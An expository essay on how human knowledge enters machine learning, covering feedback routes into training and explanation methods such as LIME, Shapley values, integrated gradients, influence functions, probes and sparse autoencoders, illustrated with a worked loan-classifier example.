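# Human knowledge in machine learning through explanations for people and feedback for models

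## Where people's knowledge enters the making of a model

Machine learning builds software by having a program adjust itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The resulting program is called a model. A bank's model might take a loan application and estimate whether the applicant will repay. The program adjusts automatically, but people have to gather the examples, decide what counts as a right answer, check the result and act on it.

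*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviews 184 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, all from one conference series between 2016 and 2025, to find where people's knowledge enters. The human inputs it describes range from labelling data to designing the model's structure and tuning the training settings. Because the survey excludes papers in which no person intervenes, it is good evidence of where knowledge enters but not of how much it helps. *A survey of domain knowledge elicitation in applied machine learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) reviews 28 papers on drawing knowledge out of experts and describes a similar range, from specifying the task to evaluating the results.

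People also learn from models, through explanations. An explanation is any account of a model's behaviour that a person receives, such as highlighted inputs, similar past cases, concepts or text. Feedback is anything people supply that changes what the model learns, such as labels, rules, comparisons, written criticism or corrected explanations. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, compare the two directions and find plenty of research on explaining models to people, but very little on letting people explain their own judgements to models.

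An explanation works if it tells the person something true and useful, and feedback works if the model learns what the person meant.

### One loan classifier, from data to decision

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "will repay" and "will not repay". Its training data is a table of past applicants. Each row holds an applicant's input features (income, debts and so on) and a label, the answer the model should learn to give.

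People decide much about a model before training starts, and some of these people are legislators. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, limits a lender's assessment to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It prohibits the use of specially protected personal data, including data on health and ethnic origin, and of social networks as a source. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026).

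People also choose what the label records. If it records loan officers' past decisions, the model learns to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. The label could instead record who repaid, but the bank knows this only for the people it lent to.

Training is easiest to follow on a deliberately tiny classifier with two input features, monthly income and monthly debt payments, both in thousands of euros. It computes a score and squeezes the score into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1:

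$$z = w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debts} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are the parameters, the part of the model that training adjusts. Suppose they start at 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. An applicant with an income of 3 and debt payments of 1 gets a score of −0.5 and a 0.38 probability of repaying. She repaid. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. For this kind of classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is 0.97 here.

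The gradient lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. For this applicant it is −1.87 for $w_1$ and −0.62 for each of the other two, so raising any of them lowers the loss. Training takes a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1 the parameters become 0.69, −1.44 and −0.44, the probability for the same applicant climbs to 0.55, and her loss falls to 0.61. Repeat this over thousands of applicants, many times, and the parameters settle where the total loss is low. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, put the whole procedure in one line:

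$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\Theta$ is the set of values they may take. The formula selects the parameters in $\Theta$ with the smallest total loss on the data.

The bank then checks the model by running it on applications kept out of the training data and counting the mistakes. Somebody must then choose the cut-off above which the bank lends, since the loss function does not set it. The choice depends on how much worse it is to make a loan that defaults than to turn away a good customer.

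The bank then uses the model to decide on loans. Suppose training ended with parameters of 0.8, −2.0 and −0.4, and the bank lends when the probability is at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 2 and debt payments of 0.8 scores −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan. If he had paid €600 a month on his debts instead of €800, his score would have been zero, which gives a probability of 0.5, and he would have got the loan.

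*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Describing how much a change in the data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to explain this, but handing over the algorithm is not enough.

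The credit directive adds a way for applicants to respond, in the same paragraph that entitles them to an explanation. Where a lender processes personal data automatically to assess creditworthiness, the applicant may ask for a clear explanation, express a view, and request a review. The applicant's response can change only the decision, and the model's parameters stay the same unless somebody at the bank takes the complaint further.

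### Larger models, and training by reward

The classifier needs no separate explanation because it has only three parameters, and anyone can see from them that debts count against an applicant. A neural network has far more parameters, up to many billions, in layers that each transform the output of the layer before. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. Because activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed after training, activations are the natural place to look for how a network handles a particular case.

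A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its first round of training needs no labels from people, because the right answer at each position is the word or piece that comes next in the text. The bank might use a language model to draft its refusal letters. To get letters in the house style, it could fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training from the model's existing parameters on a few thousand of the bank's own letters.

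Fine-tuning of this sort needs examples of good letters to copy. Reinforcement learning suits cases where people can recognise a good letter more easily than they can write one. The model, called the policy in this setting, produces a letter and receives a reward, which is a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters so that letters with high rewards become more probable and letters with low rewards less probable. The reward grades the letter the policy produced but does not show what a better one would look like. It can come from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to score outputs.

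### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

A local explanation accounts for one decision, for example by stating that €200 less in monthly debt payments would have reversed a refusal. A global explanation accounts for the whole model, for example by stating that every extra thousand of monthly income adds 0.8 to the score and every thousand of debt payments subtracts 2.0. Most explanations of complex models are local, as Dix and colleagues note, and so are most of the reasons people give each other. They imagine a selection panel that likes one candidate because of a doctorate and many publications, and another because of long industrial experience and large grants. Neither reason is false, but anyone who took either for the panel's general rule would predict the next appointment badly. An applicant who took a local explanation of a refusal for the bank's policy would predict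 the bank's decisions just as badly.

The more important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's letter gives a short employment history as the reason for the refusal. A loan officer would find this convincing, but the classifier above has no input for employment history, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. The error would be harder to spot if the model were a large network.

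Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the plausibility of an explanation with its faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because legal consequences would depend on a false account of that reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

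People also cannot tell which explanations are faithful just by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of judging explanations by whether people work better with them. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Explanations therefore have to be judged on both faithfulness and usefulness.

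The better tests of faithfulness probe the model rather than rely on human opinion, for instance by deleting the supposedly decisive words to see whether the prediction changes. Even these tests rest on assumptions. One, which Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many tests, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a loan model that relies on income and one that relies on rent could agree on every applicant in a town where income and rent rise together. An explanation is also a simplification, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to replace the verdict "faithful or not" with a measure of how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of the inputs. That seems right, though in 2020 they had no such measure and left it to the field as a challenge.

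### Turning what people say into a change of the model

Feedback has the opposite difficulty. A loan officer talks about applicants, but training can use feedback only once it is translated into a change to one of the three parts of the formula: the dataset, the loss or the permitted parameters. Chen and colleagues classify these translations by the part they change and by whether the feedback concerns particular cases (observation feedback) or the subject as a whole (domain feedback). Each of the six resulting categories has an equivalent at the bank.

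| | Change the dataset | Change the loss | Change the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain feedback** | "Nobody under 18 may have a loan": the rule labels a pile of unlabelled applications | "Do not shut out this group": a penalty for low approval rates in it | "Age should not matter past 30": the officer flattens the model's curve for age |
| **Observation feedback** | The officer labels the applications on which the model is least certain | "These two applicants deserve the same treatment": a penalty for treating such pairs differently | "These freelancers look wrong because savings are missing": savings become a new input |

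When a person's request is added to the loss function, the new loss usually has the form $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ measures how badly the model violates the request and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that violation relative to ordinary accuracy. One fairness penalty that Chen and colleagues cite is one minus the average approval probability within a protected group, which shrinks as the model approves more of the group. Because the penalty doesn't include everyone else's approval rate, it can push the two rates towards equality but doesn't guarantee that they will become equal or stay equal as the group's rate rises.

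The parameter column holds two different operations, flattening a curve and adding an input. The officer can flatten a curve only in a model simple enough to have one, such as a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature. This edits the finished model, and nobody retrains it. Adding savings as an input enlarges the space that training searches, from two weights to three in the tiny classifier, so the bank has to train the model again. People can also give feedback on the explanation itself by marking the inputs that the model should not have relied on. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes this method, which is called explanatory interactive learning.

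The same request can often go into any of the three columns. Chen and colleagues give the example of an official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. At the bank, the similar request would be that a higher income must never lower the chance of a loan. The practitioner (whoever builds and maintains the model) can add or remove examples until the data show the pattern, add a penalty for violations, or allow only parameters that obey the rule, which in the tiny classifier means keeping $w_1$ at zero or above. The officer who made the request will probably never hear that there was a choice. Only the restriction on parameters guarantees the result, since changing the examples just makes the model more likely to follow the rule, and a penalty is traded off against accuracy.

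The scheme covers learning from labelled data but not reinforcement learning, and its two levels are not always easy to tell apart. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a lawyer objects that a dataset contains too few people from a minority group. The objection is about the whole dataset, but they classify it as observation feedback because the remedy is to collect or reweight individual records.

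In *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, the journal version of the review, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) add that an expert who cares only about accuracy on cases just like the training data may have little to offer beyond what ordinary training already finds. They conclude that expert feedback helps, in some sense, only when the expert wants something besides performance, such as fairness or robustness. This conclusion fits poorly with the lower left cell of the table, where experts label uncertain cases to make the model more accurate, and it holds best where labelled data is plentiful.

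Feedback can also change a model more broadly than the person intended. In another remark about a model that predicts reoffending, the lawyer says that a certain factor "usually has limited importance". Chen and colleagues suggest either generating data in which the factor has no connection with the outcome or penalising the model for responding to it. Both methods would carry out the request, but they would also weaken the factor for every defendant, including the unusual ones the lawyer allowed for by saying "usually".

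## Explaining a single prediction by its inputs and training examples

If the bank replaces its three-parameter classifier with a neural network, people can no longer read the reason for a refusal off the parameters. They have to infer it from the network's behaviour or its training data. Studying the behaviour usually produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Studying the training data produces a list of the past applicants who most influenced the prediction.

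### LIME: a small model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs nothing from a classifier except its outputs, and it approximates the classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. For a text or an image it works like this:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels.
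2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the parts each copy still has, using at most $K$ parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In one line, LIME looks for

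$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the small model, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall, and $\Omega$ rules out any $g$ with more than $K$ parts.

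Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation of one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same quirks, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Attribution is most convincing in cases like this, where the scores only need to identify an input that no sensible model should use, and a separate test confirms the suspicion.

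To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew in advance which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them, but the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are much easier to explain than a large network. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of input parts can also hide the true reason for a prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

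The explanation also depends on the random copies, $\sigma$ and $K$. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the small model.

### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and derive their own scores from requirements instead. The scores must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, that feature's score must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet these requirements. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings among its members.

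$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP.

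Suppose a loan model's score is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.50 with income, 0.20 with job length and 0.60 with both. Two inputs allow two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Job length adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Job length first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0 |

The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the starting and final scores. Job length lowers the score by 0.10 on its own and raises it by 0.10 once income is known, so its value, the average of the two, is zero even though the model uses it.

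*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The study may have been right, but the Shapley values alone could not establish this.

Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing what to put in place of the missing inputs, because most models cannot run with blanks. For example, half the applicants in a town might have high incomes and half low ones, with rent always matching income. A model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores rent. For an applicant with a high income and a high rent, the expected output given only the rent is 1, because everyone with a high rent has a high income. Rent and income then get 0.25 each. If the method instead treats the features as independent,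 which Lundberg and Lee allow as a simplification, income gets 0.50 and rent gets 0. That describes the model better, but it requires running the model on combinations such as a high rent with a low income, which no applicant in the town has.

Every Shapley value also depends on a comparison group. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average. The man the tiny classifier refused had an income of 2 and debt payments of 0.8. If the average applicant has 2.5 and 0.5, his income contributes −0.4 to his score and his debts −0.6. If the average income is 1.5 instead, his income contributes +0.4, even though the model is the same.

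Exact Shapley values need $v(S)$ for every subset of the features. That is 4 subsets for two features and over a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the features multiply. Lundberg and Lee's general approximation, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure but replaces the distance weights with

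$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number that a copy keeps. Copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features count most. They prove that with these weights, and no penalty $\Omega$, a linear fit recovers the Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients: following the output from a baseline

If the model is a neural network and its parameters are available, a gradient gives an answer with less computation. Attribution uses the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, rather than the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is used in training. The attribution gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input increases slightly.

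Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the plain gradient can go wrong. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

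$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient of one half, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the average.

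The baseline is meant to represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however heavily the network relies on it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, an income limit of 1 and a collateral limit of 3, and the baseline for each limit is 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the income limit, because it stays the smaller of the two as both limits rise in proportion from 0 to their actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either limit alone leaves the loan at 0. The limit raised second gets the whole gain, and Shapley values average over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised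 this example in abstract form, call a preference for one result "somewhat subjective". Both results follow from the methods' definitions, so no experiment on the bank's rule could show that either is wrong.

Defenders of a method therefore tend to argue from axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in favour of integrated gradients that several sets of axioms single them out, but adds that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. So the axioms are a reason to prefer integrated gradients to other methods built in the same way, but they do not establish whether this is the right kind of answer for an applicant.

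### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all, since a map that highlights the bird can look like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if it doesn't. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both of the paper's checks. The first replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers in stages, starting at the output end, and recomputed the map after each stage. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

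Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that uses the gradients at a late layer, changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and uses no trained model.

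With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird stayed visible long afterwards. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so bright pixels on a dark background stand out even when the gradients are noise. Someone judging such a map by eye could mistake it for a real explanation.

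Failing these checks is strong evidence against using a method for any task that depends on what the model has learned, such as finding its errors. Passing them is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, since a map can change when the model changes and still misrepresent it. The results cover gradient-based methods on image classifiers, but not LIME or Shapley values.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. An image of a lone digit on a black background contains little else to highlight, so a map that stays the same for a random network may reflect the image more than a defect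 in the method. These results show that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the model altogether, but not that the maps are right in detail. The paper concedes that in general nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### What attributions cannot predict

Bilodeau and colleagues set a more practical test, which is whether a person can use the scores to predict what the model would do if one input changed. A refused applicant needs to make this kind of prediction, and so does a doctor who worries that a network is using the watermark on an X-ray.

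Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a person wants to tell two behaviours apart, for instance an output that rises with income near this applicant and one that falls. For any rule that looks only at the attribution,

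$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here the rule tests whether the output falls. Sensitivity is its chance of reporting a fall when the output falls, and specificity is its chance of not reporting one when the output rises. Each is measured on the model where the rule scores lowest. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit, so the rule cannot do better than guessing.

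To see why, suppose income is the only input, the average output is 0.30 and this applicant's output is 0.50. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.20. But the output could rise with income around this applicant in one model and fall in another, with both models giving this applicant 0.50. Both can still average 0.30 because they differ at other incomes. The attribution is 0.20 in either case, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a higher income would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

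The theorem assumes a baseline that includes cases fairly different from the applicant and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks. It does not cover LIME or the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient does reveal whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave much better, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test examples, moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered locally. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable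 to guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues' image results deserve less weight than their tabular results, because the image tests scored single pixels and people don't read saliency maps one pixel at a time. The tabular results matter more here because loan applications are also tabular data.

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant only to account for the difference between the average output and this applicant's score, and that the 0.20 does this correctly. This seems right, but most people would want to use the number to answer the question above.

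*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for extremely simple functions when some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the worked example, income and job length would get 0.30 as a pair, so nobody would have to divide the effect of their combination between them, but the explanation would be coarser.

### Counterfactual explanations

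If the question is what would change the decision, the direct method is to try changes on the model until the decision flips. Bilodeau and colleagues make the same point more generally: once somebody has defined the task, simply running the model many times can outperform elaborate attribution methods. A counterfactual explanation reports the smallest change that works:

$$x^{*} = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.5$$

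The tiny classifier would also approve the man it refused if he earned €500 more a month instead of cutting his debt payments by €200. Which change counts as smaller depends on the distance $d$, and someone has to choose $d$ and exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application. But it shows only one way to get a different answer, and it may stop being true when the bank retrains the model.

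### Influence functions: tracing a prediction to its training examples

The methods so far take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask instead how a prediction would differ if one example had been missing from the training data. The honest way to find out is to delete the example and train again, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They compute how the loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

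$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor is the training example's pull on the parameters. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, so its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data counteracts that pull. The leftmost factor converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in the test loss. Deleting one of $n$ examples lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

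The approximation is easy to see in a model with a single parameter. Suppose a bank's model predicts the same repayment rate for everybody and is trained with squared error on ten past borrowers, seven of whom repaid. The parameter is then 0.70. If the bank deletes one defaulter from the training data, the influence calculation predicts a new value of 0.77. Retraining on the remaining nine borrowers gives 7/9, or about 0.78.

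The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang tested a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, they found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted changes and those from actual retraining.

Influence functions can find problems that are not apparent from a model's parameters. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The classifier then misclassified many children. Its coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But in the prediction for one misclassified child, the four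 children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss or checking at random. Influence functions are therefore useful for feedback as well as explanation, because people with limited time can use them to choose which labels to check.

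The training examples that influence a prediction don't have to resemble the input. When Koh and Liang asked which training pictures had helped an Inception network recognise a fish, some of the most helpful were pictures of dogs. For text classifiers, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) offers influence as an alternative to highlighting words in the input. A training example gets a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, but a person who understands the score may still not see why the example mattered.

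### The step to large language models

A language model's answer is a long series of predictions, so someone must first choose which ones to explain. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per word, or 10,000 to 150,000 for a whole 500-word answer. A developer might accept that for one alarming answer, but probably not for every answer a service gives.

Computing exact Shapley values for the words of a 1,000-word prompt is infeasible because the number of subsets has 302 digits. Sampling subsets makes the calculation manageable, but most of the sampled prompts would be fragments unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such inputs could distort Shapley attributions for any deep network. If the prompt has ten paragraphs, treating each as one feature reduces the work to 1,024 runs and leaves more natural text, but it doesn't show which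 sentence in a paragraph mattered.

Influence functions are harder to apply to large language models. A language model with a billion parameters is about 380,000 times as large as the network in Koh and Liang's retraining check, so their correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates would be at that size. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computation as a full pass of training over the data. A practical search would have to start from a shortlist of candidate documents, and it would miss any influential document left off the list.

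Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one training example might not be very useful. If thousands of documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. It would be more useful to know what happens without the whole group. Koh and Liang left that question open because their approximation relies on the model not changing very much.

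## Explaining what happens inside the model

Attributions connect a prediction to the prompt, and influence functions connect it to the training data, but neither shows what the network computes in between. Anyone who has the parameters can record those computations. A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token at every layer, it computes a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers, called activations. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token.

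People can't interpret several thousand numbers directly, so researchers take two steps to get from them to a statement such as "the model recognised this email as a test". They first look for a pattern in the vectors that correlates with a concept people have a word for. They then change the pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the statement is true. An explanation that hasn't been tested this way may be plausible without being faithful to what happens inside the model.

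### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. To build one for "this applicant is self-employed", a researcher collects applications from self-employed people and from employees, runs the bank's network on all of them, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The probe can have the same form as the tiny loan classifier, with activations in place of income and debts. It learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$ that make the score $w \cdot h + b$ high for the self-employed and low for employees. A version that needs less computation takes $w$ to be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Both methods give a direction in the space of activations and a score for any new application.

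An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about self-employment, but the network may not use it. Suppose the activations at some layer are two numbers, and the later layers compute the loan score as $3h_1 + 0h_2$. If $h_2$ is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for the rest, a probe can detect self-employment perfectly, but erasing $h_2$ would not change any decision. Large networks can carry a lot of unused information like this, because training doesn't force a layer to discard what later layers don't use. A complicated probe may also compute the concept itself from other information in the activations.

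Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations. If $v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$ removes the concept, and adding a multiple of $v$ strengthens it. In the example, removing $h_2$ leaves the score unchanged, which shows that the probe found information the model doesn't use to compute the score. Interventions can also mislead. Removing a concept may have no effect because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, and adding a very large multiple of $v$ can create activations that no real input produces. To avoid mistaking general damage for evidence about the concept, researchers can compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

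Concept activation vectors combine the reading with a small version of this test. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras supplies pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations, and the direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector. For each zebra picture, the method then computes

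$$S = \nabla_h f(h) \cdot v$$

where $f$ is the network's output for "zebra". $S$ is the rate at which the output rises as the activations move slightly towards stripes. The explanation is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive.

In the loan example, the gradient is $(3, 0)$ and self-employment lies along $(0, 1)$, so $S$ is correctly zero. But $S$ depends on the examples that people supply. If the self-employed applicants in the researcher's sample also average 0.75 more on $h_1$, the difference between the averages points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $S$ becomes 1.8. The researcher would then attribute to self-employment an effect that comes from $h_1$. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures or new employees would not reveal the mistake if the bias is in the concept examples. Concept bottleneck models avoid the search by computing every prediction from concepts that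 people chose before training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches without a list. It rests on the hypothesis that a layer represents far more concepts than it has numbers, which is possible if each concept has its own direction and few are active at once. The input is a large collection of activations from ordinary text. The output is a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, usually many more than there are numbers in $h$, and a strength $f_j$ for every direction on every activation:

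$$f = \text{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises using many directions. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without using fewer directions.

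The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reconstruct the activation vector $(3, 4)$ with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ reconstructs it with a strength of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore tends to learn a single direction for this combination if it keeps recurring in the data. That direction is an internal feature that may represent a concept.

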